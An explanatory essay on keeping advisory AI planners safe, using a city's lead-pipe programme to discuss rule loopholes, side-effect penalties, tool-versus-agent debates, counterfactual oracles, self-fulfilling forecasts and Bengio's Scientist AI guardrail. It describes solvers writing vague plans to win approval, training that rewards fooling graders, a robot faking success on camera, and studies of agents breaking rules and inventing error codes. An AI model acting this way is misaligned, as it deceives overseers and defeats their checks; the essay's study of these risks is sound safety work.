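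The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acknowledged this effect when it proposed new lead rules in *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2019). *To Dose, or Not to Dose?*, which Remmel wrote for an association of sewage utilities, reports that the proposal still barred water suppliers from rejecting phosphate merely because it would add to the load on sewage works. The EPA had considered the side effect and put lead first. If an authority's rules omit the river, the solver cannot tell from them whether the authority made the same choice or forgot the river.

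If the authority then adds a rule that no more phosphorus may reach the river, the solver could keep the phosphate, repair the leaks and have the sewage works remove what arrives there. The Sustainable Phosphorus Alliance's *Holistic Drinking Water Quality Using Less Phosphorus* cites a 2014 study that predicted how sewage works around Chesapeake Bay would respond to extra phosphorus. The most common predicted change, at 88 per cent, was adding more aluminium sulfate, which protects the river but leaves more sludge to dispose of. *Assessing the Impacts of Lead Corrosion Control on the Microbial Ecology* warns that excess phosphate may also feed microbes inside the water pipes, which a rule about sludge would not cover.

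### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives this pattern its name. Let u(x) be the score of plan x on the stated problem, X the set of plans the solver's search can find, and Aₖ the set of plans that pass the first k rules. A solver that looks for the best permitted plan returns

xₖ = the plan with the highest u(x) in X ∩ Aₖ

If people dislike xₖ, they write rule k + 1 to exclude it. The solver then returns the best plan that remains, which is often a close variant of xₖ because similar plans score well for similar reasons. This procedure doesn't check whether the new plan's outcome lies in the target set G.

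The search may even favour plans that cause unlisted harms. Protecting the river costs money, so a plan that neglects it has more of the 250 million dollars left to spend on lead, and it scores higher if the score counts only lead.

More capable solvers make the problem worse because they can find more options while the rules stay the same. In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and at first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on the list, then to paying humans to administer heroin. After each correction, the behaviour looks fine until the AI improves again. A set of rules that worked with one solver is therefore only weak evidence that the rules will work with a more capable one.

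A finite list of rules can work in a small enough domain. If someone forbids a tic-tac-toe program to play in the centre, no other square is nearly equivalent, and a person can confirm this by checking all nine. Nobody can check every way of running a water system. Translating the rules into formal logic would make them more precise, but it would not add any rules that people forgot to include.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied on Arbital's page that a system which maximises a goal minus a list of ad hoc penalties looks doomed, so sensible developers would instead build one that learns what people want. This is a good reply on behalf of developers, but an authority has to use whatever solver it has bought, so it needs to know how well that solver fills the gaps in the authority's rules.

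### How well current systems fill the gaps

A good human engineer would ask about the river unprompted. Experiments in 2026 found AI systems unreliable at this, although the experiments tested agents that act through software tools rather than solvers that write plans.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements that the user never mentions but the agent could discover. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes active projects and files with no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the tasks. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed, so the results overstate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, and stronger models have since appeared. A more informative result is that many agents didn't look for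 the relevant facts before acting. The advisory solver cannot look for anything outside its inputs, so if the river matters, somebody has to include it in those inputs.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects. It gave 11 models 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2 per cent made at least one unauthorised change. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four models also added a comment to a linked internal ticket. Most of the unauthorised changes came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but made a change without asking in 38.8 per cent of those runs. When the request was clear and the model completed it, only 4.1 per cent of runs included an unauthorised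 change.

Where people write a rule also affects how often agents break it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. In one version the user stated the rule in the request, and in another it appeared only in an internal document that the request pointed to. Across 12 open models, agents broke the rule in 4.7 per cent of runs when it was in the request and 32.2 per cent when it was only in the document. Instructions and reminders to keep going until the task was complete raised these rates to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent.

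When the agents were under pressure to finish, 98.3 per cent of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on their screen. In a sample of those violations, 89 per cent of the agents had written the rule down in their reasoning before breaking it. The failure is not inevitable, since under the same pressure GLM 5.3 broke only 1.0 per cent of the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 per cent.

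For the water authority, this is a reason to keep r and d separate. If the sewage works has a permit that limits its phosphorus, the authority should copy the limit into the rules rather than rely on the solver to respect a permit somewhere in the data. But if the list of rules is very long, the solver may follow its prohibitions less reliably. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) ran 4,416 trials on models from seven providers and found this effect in long contexts, though the models kept following positive instructions. A long list can also become impossible to satisfy. The solver should then refuse, but *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) found that agents facing irreconcilable rules made things up, including error codes.

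### Four repairs

Researchers have proposed ways to restrict a plan without listing everything that could go wrong, but each leaves the phosphate case at least partly unsolved.

**Penalties for side effects.** "Bad effect" is a complicated idea, but "big effect" might be simpler. The solver could choose the plan that maximises

u(x) − λ·I(x)

where I(x) measures how much the plan changes the world compared with doing nothing, and λ sets how much that counts. Arbital's example is a machine that has to fill a cauldron. A self-replicating robot would fill it but go on to flood inhabited areas, so a penalty on large changes should favour a bucket.

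The difficulty is in defining I. A strong search could reduce the measured change by freezing everything in place or by altering people's brains so that they notice nothing. It could also cancel out the benefits. If less lead means fewer sick children, a plan could lower its score for change by making some children sick in another way. Even if the search does none of this, the authority still has to decide how a kilogram of phosphorus in the river compares with a kilometre of dug-up road. It also has to set λ high enough for the penalty to have an effect, but not so high that the best-scoring plan is to leave the lead where it is.

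In **conservative planning**, the solver stays close to examples people have already approved. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" and "odd numbers between 3 and 19" both fit, but a conservative solver uses the second because it admits far fewer new cases. Similarly, a machine that has seen twenty good burritos should cook a very similar twenty-first, even if no one has shown it a poisonous burrito labelled as bad.

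This would exclude most bizarre plans but not phosphate, which would be near the top of any list of approved examples because utilities have used it for decades. Even a familiar treatment can cause new kinds of damage in a city with leakier pipes or a more sensitive river. Conservatism also removes much of the reason for consulting a superintelligence, since the authority's own engineers can already produce plans that resemble earlier ones.

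**Flagging unusual steps.** The solver could mark steps that depart from the examples, or instructions that have more than one reasonable meaning. Arbital gives the example of a system trained on photographs of camouflaged tanks taken on sunny days and empty forests taken on cloudy days. The system might learn to detect tanks or only sunshine, so it should ask which was intended. The advisory solver cannot ask partway through a run, but it can return the question with its plan or as the reason for a refusal. The authority can then run it again with better inputs.

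*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested the effect of an extra instruction telling models to stop and ask before changing anything the user had not named or contacting anyone outside the organisation. Across three models on 115 of the paper's harder tasks, unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71 per cent, but completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. With GPT-5.4, for example, the share of runs with an unauthorised change fell from 18.3 to 5.2 per cent, while the completion rate fell from 95.7 to 79.1 per cent. The experiment did not simulate user replies, which would presumably have allowed some of the unfinished tasks to go ahead.

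Flagging also depends on the system recognising what is unusual or unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked for clarification when their constraints were vague. It advises users to state their constraints before handing over the work, which still leaves the person writing the rules to make them clear.

**Mild optimisation** is Arbital's term for stopping once a solution is good enough. A system that tries as hard as it can to minimise its impact may find a loophole in the definition of impact. A mild optimiser told to paint a car would paint it reasonably well, with reasonably few side effects, and then stop.

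That is hard to make precise. A rule to accept any plan above some threshold sets no upper limit on effort, so a plan to build an unrestrained optimiser might pass because it would certainly clear the threshold. The main drawback for the authority is a worse plan, perhaps one that meets the lead target for 200 million dollars when 120 million would have been enough. In return, the solver has less reason to use strange methods. But the phosphate plan is not strange, and a mild search would probably find it among the first plans that are good enough.

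Christiano would treat all four repairs as part of a learning problem. If people reject plans with huge side effects, the system can learn to avoid such plans, along with anything else people object to. Yudkowsky replied that predicting every human objection is probably much harder than keeping effects small and asking about the large ones. Christiano himself described one way learning can go wrong. Researchers had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position that looked right on camera. Adding data about the robot's joints seems to have fixed the problem. A water authority could find it harder to notice that its solver had learned to write plans that only look harmless to reviewers.

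### Leaving things out of the data

Facts about the operators would help a solver influence them. If it knows that the operations manager worries about bad press, it could present a risky step as the way to avoid a scandal. Facts about the wider world would help it write a plan with aims outside the city. Arbital discusses a "behaviorist genie" that understands materials extremely well but has at most a very limited model of human minds. Such a system might invent a new pipe lining but have little idea how to persuade anyone to use it.

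Removing the manager's name from the data will not achieve this if the solver already knows a great deal about people. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), K. Eric Drexler proposed a way to build a solver that starts out knowing very little, by separating the capacity to learn from the knowledge a system has acquired. Infants show that a learner can have the capacity without the knowledge, since they can learn any language but start out knowing no words.

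The method assumes that developers already have an AI capable of improving other AIs. They would normally ask it to make a system smarter. Drexler has them ask for a smaller one:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, smallest size that still passes the tests) → distilled AI

The first argument is the system that does the rewriting, and the second is the system it rewrites. MDL stands for minimum description length, so "smallest" means the shortest description. The tests check whether the product can still learn a wide range of subjects from suitable lessons. The process therefore keeps the ability to learn and removes vocabulary, history and other facts, which take up space and are easy to teach again. Plans directed at the outside world should disappear too, because they have to contain facts about it.

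Developers then teach the distilled learner from a recorded curriculum, a practice Drexler calls knowledge metering. For the water problem, the curriculum might include chemistry, hydraulics and construction but no psychology or politics. Developers restore the system to a saved state before each new task, so it cannot carry information from one task to the next. In practice, these steps could keep the advisory solver to its three inputs.

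Drexler admits that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system might infer from informal knowledge of the world. Pipe maps show the layout of streets and roughly when people built them. A budget in dollars narrows down the country. The rules, which the authority cannot withhold, indicate what officials worry about. Drexler also notes that in some fields the tasks carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. Resetting the solver stops this information from building up but does not remove what is in the current question.

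The larger difficulty is that a good plan needs much of the data one would like to withhold. Crews cannot replace a pipe under a kitchen without the householder's consent, so the plan has to anticipate how householders will react. Avoiding side effects takes even more knowledge. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) gives the example of Medicare Part D, an American programme that was meant to make medicines affordable for older people but unexpectedly created barriers for those on low incomes. Nobody could foresee that from the prices of medicines alone. Likewise, a solver cannot warn about phosphorus in the river if it knows nothing about the river.

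Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system can stay focused on a bounded task while having broad knowledge of the world, and that such knowledge can improve translation. Translation is an easier case than writing a five-year plan, though, because the original text largely determines what a good answer looks like, while a plan leaves the solver far more freedom.

Drexler's 2015 paper suggests dividing the work among specialists as a compromise. In its design for an engineering system, some components generate designs, others evaluate them, and a separate one talks to the users. The water authority could have one component write plans from the pipe maps and chemistry, and give information about the river and the sewage works only to a second component that scores those plans. Neither would need information about the operations manager. Drexler warns that safe specialists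 can still combine into a system whose capabilities nobody has effectively limited. The scores can also reveal information that the first component wasn't given. If fifty plans that use phosphate get low scores, that component has good evidence that there is a river.

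## What the solver optimises when it writes a plan

The authority's inputs will permit many plans, however carefully it writes them, and the solver has to choose one. It might look for the steps that would work best, or for the document that would have the best effect on whoever reads it. The second would make the solver an agent. In both cases it returns text and stops, so isolating the machine does not reveal how the solver chose.

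### Karnofsky's planner and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky thought it would be a category error to describe a planning program as wanting something, because instructions to calculate and summarise don't tell it to maximise anything. The program might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but it would do so by mistake, not to deceive the user. Karnofsky also gave the example of Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson can compete as a contestant or just list its candidate answers with a score beside each.

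In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky wrote the idea as a short program. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, uses a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score.

Yudkowsky objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that this program has four "magical" components, meaning that nobody has described how they work. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict what each action would do, find a good action without trying all of them, and explain the result.

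The Rubik's Cube shows that finding a good action can be hard even when predicting its result is easy. Anyone can work out what a given sequence of turns will do, but it took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to write a program that solves every position in twenty or fewer. People did this by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new software. To beat people at such problems, a planner must also be able to do original research, which takes far more than searching a larger map as a route finder does.

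Explaining the plan creates a different problem. If someone asks Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If the owner changes the scoring function to also reward plans people can understand, the program will select explanations partly for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

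Some critics on LessWrong objected more generally that writing a plan is itself an action. The plan changes the world once somebody reads it, and the people who carry it out are in effect acting for the program. This is true, but a plan can have effects without being selected for them. A search through possible plans can rank them without ever scoring how its own output will affect the reader.

Suppose somebody tests a new planner by asking how to make as many paperclips as possible. The plan that would yield the most paperclips if people carried it out is probably monstrous, so showing it to them would yield none, because they would refuse. A program that returns this plan anyway is not choosing plans by the effect of showing them to people.

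In *Can We Evaluate the "Tool Versus Agent" AGI Prediction?* (2023), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor judged both camps fairly wrong. The language models of the time were much more general than supporters of tools had expected. They were also hardly agentic, although the contributor had expected such general ability to require agency. This supports Karnofsky's narrower claim that a system can have general ability without agency, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence. By 2025 the leading companies were concentrating on building general agents anyway.

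### Two ways to score the same plan

The paperclip planner and the program that advises the patient use different scores. Much of the dispute becomes clearer once these have names. For the lead problem, they are:

execution score of x = P(lead target met | crews carry out x)

display score of x = P(lead target met | the authority sees x)

The display score includes the authority's decision. Suppose that the target is certain to be missed if the authority rejects the plan, and that the solver is comparing three documents:

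| Document | Chance of success if crews carry it out | Chance of approval | Display score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the pipes, with the road closures described plainly | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Add phosphate only | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Replace the pipes, with the road closures described vaguely | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

Pipe replacement has the highest execution score, and the description doesn't affect that score. But the vague description has a much higher display score than the plain one. A solver that maximises the display score therefore has a reason to mislead the authority, even though it is pursuing exactly the goal the authority gave it.

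A plan with a high execution score can still be unsafe. The phosphate still reaches the river if no rule prevents it. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), a reply to Karnofsky, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the AI that wrote a plan is the most powerful resource available to anyone carrying it out. The best plans might therefore include building another AI with certain motives, or repeatedly returning to the same one for advice. Such steps could score well because they would work, without any attempt to fool the reader.

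Armstrong also imagined a plan to kill people one at a time. Anyone who started carrying it out would stop after the second death, so the plan would fail. He concluded that a tool would propose only plans that people could not stop or would never want to stop, and that such plans would have to be seductive.

This conclusion depends on what "carry out" means. If the solver scores plans as if crews complete every step whatever happens, the murderous plan can rank first, where the gatekeeper will see it and reject it. If the solver predicts when people will stop a plan, plans that nobody can stop have an advantage. The first method is safer for the gatekeeper but produces worse plans, because it would ignore householders who refuse to let crews into their kitchens. A useful solver has to predict how people will react to the work but leave out how the gatekeeper will react to the written plan.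 The two reactions overlap when, for example, a step asks the gatekeeper to approve more money.

The display score has some merit. A commenter on Armstrong's essay noted that if the calculation includes people's willingness to accept a plan, it will drop plans they would obviously refuse. The authority would no longer have to read proposals to evacuate the city. But the score also rewards leaving an objectionable step out of the description while keeping it in the plan.

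An indifferent solver would have no particular reason to describe the road closures plainly either. The program still needs a rule for choosing a summary, and Armstrong thought that writing this rule was nearly the whole problem. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, a plan to alter their minds until they agree would qualify. People can't choose the rule by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. They can practise on small problems with known answers, but a rule that works for a bridge may not work for a plan that affects a whole society. The authority's problem is closer to designing a bridge, and outside engineers could at least compare the summary with the full list of steps.

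### A planning oracle in four parts

A LessWrong commenter named Eli, in notes responding to Yudkowsky's reply, sketched a machine that tries to keep these jobs separate:

- The request parser turns an ordinary sentence into a specific goal, using common sense about what the person means. It can ask follow-up questions.
- The simulator assumes that the goal has been achieved and generates hundreds or even millions of plans that lead there, with a simulation of how each would play out.
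- The human model ranks the plans by how much the person would like them.
- The interface lets the person explore the best plans. It explains them in very simple language, writes textbooks if the plan relies on a new science, and points out the consequences that would probably upset the person most.

Eli almost wrote that the human model should rank plans by how likely people are to approve them, but saw that this would reward deceiving people. The final wording is much better because it refers to how much people would like the actual consequences. This makes the ranking a kind of execution score with human values built in.

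Eli listed four gaps in the design. Nobody knows how to search such a large space of plans without the search producing an optimiser with goals of its own. The machine also needs to stay uncertain about what is right without running into known problems with how it would defer to people. It needs an extremely good model of human preferences and a way to tell whether the model is good enough. Finally, the planning module might find plans that rank highly only because they exploit blind spots in that model. Eli thought the design would be feasible if these problems had solutions, but that is a lot to assume because together they cover much of alignment.

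The interface does not make up for preferences missing from the human model, because it warns people only about consequences that the model predicts will upset them. The ranking omits those preferences too. Eli's partial remedy was to have very large numbers of users explore the simulations at length. This might be practical for a pipe programme, because residents could look up their own street.

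### How training can produce the wrong score

A developer may want a solver that maximises the execution score but have no direct way to train one, because the true result of a five-year plan, for example, takes five years to arrive. The developer could instead have experts read and grade plans, but the grade depends on how the document affects the expert. If plans with vague paragraphs about road closures get slightly better grades, training will favour vague paragraphs. Experts can mark down the manipulative plans they notice, but the ones they miss can still get high grades.

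Waiting for real results would not solve this, because whether lead levels fell depends on whether the authority approved the plan, kept paying for it and believed the solver's assurances when something went wrong. Training on those results would therefore still reward the display score. To train on the execution score, a developer needs something that carries out each plan regardless of what any reader thinks, such as a computer model of the pipe network. The solver may then learn to exploit errors in the model, but it would gain nothing by persuading people.

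Bengio and colleagues identify two ways present methods can produce goals that nobody specified. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, which may include imitating human drives. Developers then often reward the answers that people prefer, so training selects answers for their effect on those people. Even a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system can learn a goal that gives the right behaviour in training and testing but different behaviour later. If all the plans in training were easy to judge, experts would approve exactly the plans that worked, and the training record could not show whether the solver had learned to produce plans that work or plans that experts approve.

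The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so reading the solver's reasoning may not reveal what it optimises.

Rewarding only accuracy also has problems. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, points out that a system rewarded for good answers might steer its users towards easy and useless questions. It might also act to make the world simpler and therefore easier to predict. The advisory solver has no memory, which makes it harder to do either over many answers, but a single answer can still change the situation it describes.

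### Answers that make themselves true

Suppose the solver's plan forecasts its own chance of success. If the forecast is 95 per cent, the city funds the programme in full and it probably works, but if the forecast is 40 per cent, councillors cut the budget and the programme probably fails. Either forecast could be accurate, so requiring accuracy would not determine which one the solver gives.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives a similar example about a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.1, the chance becomes 0.1, and if it announces 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 also comes true, but only precariously. In symbols, with f(p) for the chance of success after the oracle announces p, a self-consistent answer satisfies

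f(p) = p

and here there are three. Heitzig argues that picking one of them is a decision about the founder's future, made for reasons that her question did not supply. A capable system could learn to use that freedom.

A scoring rule can also favour one self-fulfilling forecast over another. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) distinguishes a self-fulfilling prediction from one that earns the highest expected score once its own influence on the outcome is counted. If the penalty is the squared error, a self-fulfilling forecast that the company will succeed with probability p has an average penalty of p(1 − p). The penalty is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 for 0.8, so the score gives the oracle no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1. If the pessimistic forecast were 0.02 instead of 0.1, its penalty would be about 0.02, the lowest of the three. An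 oracle that chose among the self-fulfilling forecasts by score would announce 0.02, and the company would almost certainly fail. The oracle would choose that forecast only because near-certain events are easier to forecast.

Heitzig's remedy is to let the oracle influence people but not choose what it reports. A fixed rule determines the set of probabilities it reports. The calculation starts with the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer. It adds the chance that would result from announcing that number, then the chances that would result from announcing each combination of the numbers found so far, and so on, including any limits the numbers approach. The oracle reports the smallest set that reproduces itself in this way. Heitzig proves that this set always exists and that it contains only one number if the announcement has no effect.

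Suppose that the founder would have a 0.3 chance if the oracle stayed silent, and that more optimistic announcements always lead to better results. Announcing 0.3 would discourage some investors, announcing the resulting lower number would discourage more, and the sequence would fall towards 0.1. The version of the method that reports ranges would give 0.1 to 0.3, leaving out 0.9 even though announcing 0.9 would also make it come true. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling value would have to cover at least 0.1 to 0.9, which is accurate but too wide to be much help to somebody deciding whether to quit her job. The method also applies to forecasts rather than lists of steps, and although an authority can act on a range of probabilities, it cannot send crews to carry out a range of plans.

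### Rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, took a different approach with their counterfactual oracle. They deliberately assumed the worst: that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it maximises its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to set it free. Their design tries to make that answer worthless to it. (Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the answers it may choose from.)

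On a small, random share of occasions, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The system waits to see what happens in the world, compares it with the answer and pays the reward. On all other occasions the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there is not. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an honest estimate of the average. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one example.

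Suppose an oracle forecasts a company's profit, its forecast is erased unread one time in a hundred, and its reward in those cases is minus the squared error. If nobody reads the forecast, the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. A forecast of 6 is wrong by 2 either way, so its expected reward is 0.01 × (−4) = −0.04. A forecast of 8 is right half the time and wrong by 4 the other half, so its expected reward is 0.01 × (−8) = −0.08, which is worse than that of the honest 6. The oracle can't increase its reward by choosing a number that would panic investors, because the reward is zero whenever investors see the forecast.

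Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network and 26 invented companies. Each company would earn between 0 and 25 if no forecast was published. If one was published, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the network's forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the network forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unpublished forecasts but never on published ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if no forecast was published.

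Heitzig's main objection to such questions is that they describe the wrong world, because anyone who reads the answer knows that the condition "nobody reads this" is false. In the company example, the counterfactual answer is 6, but a forecast that stayed true after publication would have to be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An investor who knows how the oracle works can still use 6 as a baseline and estimate the effect of publication separately. For something like next winter's rainfall, which no forecast can change, the two answers are the same.

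Plans are harder to score because they can be judged by their results only if somebody carries them out, and in an erasure nobody reads them. The automatic system would have to have the plan carried out, with no gatekeeper, on the occasions that determine the oracle's reward. This would remove the main protection of the advisory design. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge a version of this limit when they note that asking whether a medical treatment will work gives a useful answer only if people test the treatment after an erasure.

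The authority could use the oracle to compare plans that its own engineers have written. It might choose a programme for one district of 900 homes, commit to carrying it out whatever the oracle answers, and ask what the lead level will be after a year. An erasure then causes no difficulty, because the work goes ahead and instruments can measure the result. To compare five programmes, the authority needs a way to ensure that the one it asks about goes ahead after an erasure, perhaps by assigning programmes to districts beforehand. The engineers still have to devise the programmes, which is a large part of what the authority wanted a superintelligence to do.

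The method also requires that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. The argument also assumes that the oracle maximises this reward within a single question. If training has given it some other goal, a reward of zero for persuading people will not stop it from trying to persuade them.

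### Scientist AI: a predictor with no stake in the outcome

The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues included a precaution like the counterfactual oracle. The system could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no effect. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead let their Predictor forecast the effects of its own answers, and try to ensure that its training never rewards one effect over another.

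The method's first step, called contextualisation, separates facts from claims in the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements are entered as facts. Nearly everything else is entered as a record that somebody made a statement, with the source and date. For example, the statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards is recorded only as something the Flat Earth Society claimed.

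If a manufacturer's brochure promises that a pipe lining will last fifty years, the Predictor learns that the manufacturer wrote this. As part of explaining why, it must estimate the probability that the lining will last that long. The authority can then ask about the lining itself and should not get an imitation of the brochure. The Predictor likewise treats a threat or a sales pitch in the data as something to explain rather than a way of speaking to copy. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion has to achieve but give no algorithm for it, and it matters a great deal whether it works for subjects in which nearly all the data are claims.

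The Predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and the fixed data. The training must be consequence-invariant, which means that no reward, penalty or choice between versions may depend on how a Predictor's released answers affect, or would affect, the world. This rules out the natural practice of releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts held up better, because that would reward any version that had made its forecasts come true. Observations made after release can enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

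The Predictor may still predict consequences. For example, it can learn that a forecast of water shortages will cause people to fill their baths, but its training score must not depend on whether they do.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement. If a swap of possible futures leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. They illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step, partly under the influence of the published prediction. Swapping up and down leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. A Predictor that respects this symmetry and pulls the number towards +5 must therefore pull just as hard towards −5, so it cannot steer the number to +5 from every side. But it could steer towards 0, which the swap leaves in place. The requirement therefore rules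 out only steering that would break an available symmetry, and outsiders would find it difficult to test from the Predictor's answers whether training had met it.

Before release, each answer has to pass a guardrail. Designers name a harmful event H, and the Predictor estimates its probability if the system releases the answer q and if it withholds it. The guardrail calculates

Δ = logit P(H | release q) − logit P(H | withhold q)

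where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), and counts any decrease as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system returns no prediction. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, for instance, Δ is about 0.69. The comparison assumes that silence is the safe choice, which it may not be if a hospital is waiting to hear whether its water is fit to drink.

When several answers would be self-fulfilling, the surrounding code picks one by explicit rules that people have audited, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig suggests replacing this step with the set-valued method because it would leave less to judgement. An audited rule is less elegant, but it would let the designers favour the founder's success over her failure, which many people would want.

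### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a bad Predictor could wave its own dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with permanent silence. The argument runs as follows:

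1. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the Bayesian posterior.
2. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation, before training starts.
3. Assume that training never multiplies the dangerous share of a band by more than C.
4. After training, the dangerous share of every band is then at most C × R. The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of these shares, so

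P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The bound holds at every step of training, so it also covers Predictors that are not yet very accurate. The mathematics is just the weighted average in step 4, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small.

The argument for R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could gradually damage its users. To harm 100 people, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages per person, always in the dangerous direction. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

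Bengio and colleagues state that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. This caveat is very important because neural networks generalise, so one mistaken belief, for example that slow changes in a user's mood are harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors together. They allow for something like this in an appendix, noting that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors line up with the ways Predictors in a band typically differ. They also require training to give real weight to questions about safety, so a shared error of this kind would at least increase the loss, though it may still not be rare.

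The case for a small C rests on consequence-invariance. If training never receives a signal about the effects of answers, it does not directly select for Predictors that cause harm. It could still favour them if dangerousness happened to correlate with something that training does respond to. The argument is a sensible reason to remove the most obvious source of danger, but it does not give a value for C, and nobody can currently calculate C or R. Researchers could show that R is not small by searching a band and finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

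The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, which can differ from the actual danger. If the data contain no sign that a treatment chemical reacts badly with old pipe joints, even a perfectly trained Predictor will not predict the reaction, and the resulting harm does not count as a failure under the theorem. The designers must separately check that the guardrail works over a series of answers, since many small increases in risk can add up.

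Bengio and colleagues' argument also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of an honest Predictor, rigged data or starting beliefs, hostile queries, or interactions between several Predictors. It only partly addresses the possibility that a system knows things it does not express. The argument does address the danger that a Predictor accidentally acquires goals of its own. This is narrower than safety in general, but it is the danger Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were mostly arguing about.

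### Turning the predictor into a planner

To get a plan from the Predictor, developers have to add a program that proposes lists of steps, uses the Predictor to forecast how each would turn out, and returns the best. Bengio and colleagues call this program a scaffold. Because it selects outputs for their predicted effects, it supplies the agency that the Predictor is meant to lack. Bengio and colleagues accept that the combined system may be an agent, and their theorem does not cover the safety of scaffolds that act as agents.

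This arrangement still has an advantage over a solver that does everything inside one network, because the score is in code that people can read. Developers can have the scaffold rank plans by the execution score, which is the chance of meeting the lead target if crews carry out x, and never by how the authority will react to the document. The guardrail would consider that reaction only when checking whether the document is safe to release. Karnofsky's separation between calculating and reporting would then be built into the software instead of depending on what a network has learned.

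Even if the Predictor is entirely disinterested, the search can select a plan because the Predictor misjudged it, which is essentially Eli's fourth gap. Suppose the Predictor greatly overestimates the chance of success for one plan in 10,000. A person who asks about a handful of plans will probably never meet one of these, but a scaffold that tries a million will meet about a hundred. Because the scaffold keeps the plans with the highest estimates, the overestimated ones will tend to collect at the top of its list. If another AI with goals of its own proposes the candidates, it may look for such errors on purpose.

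## Limiting the set of possible answers

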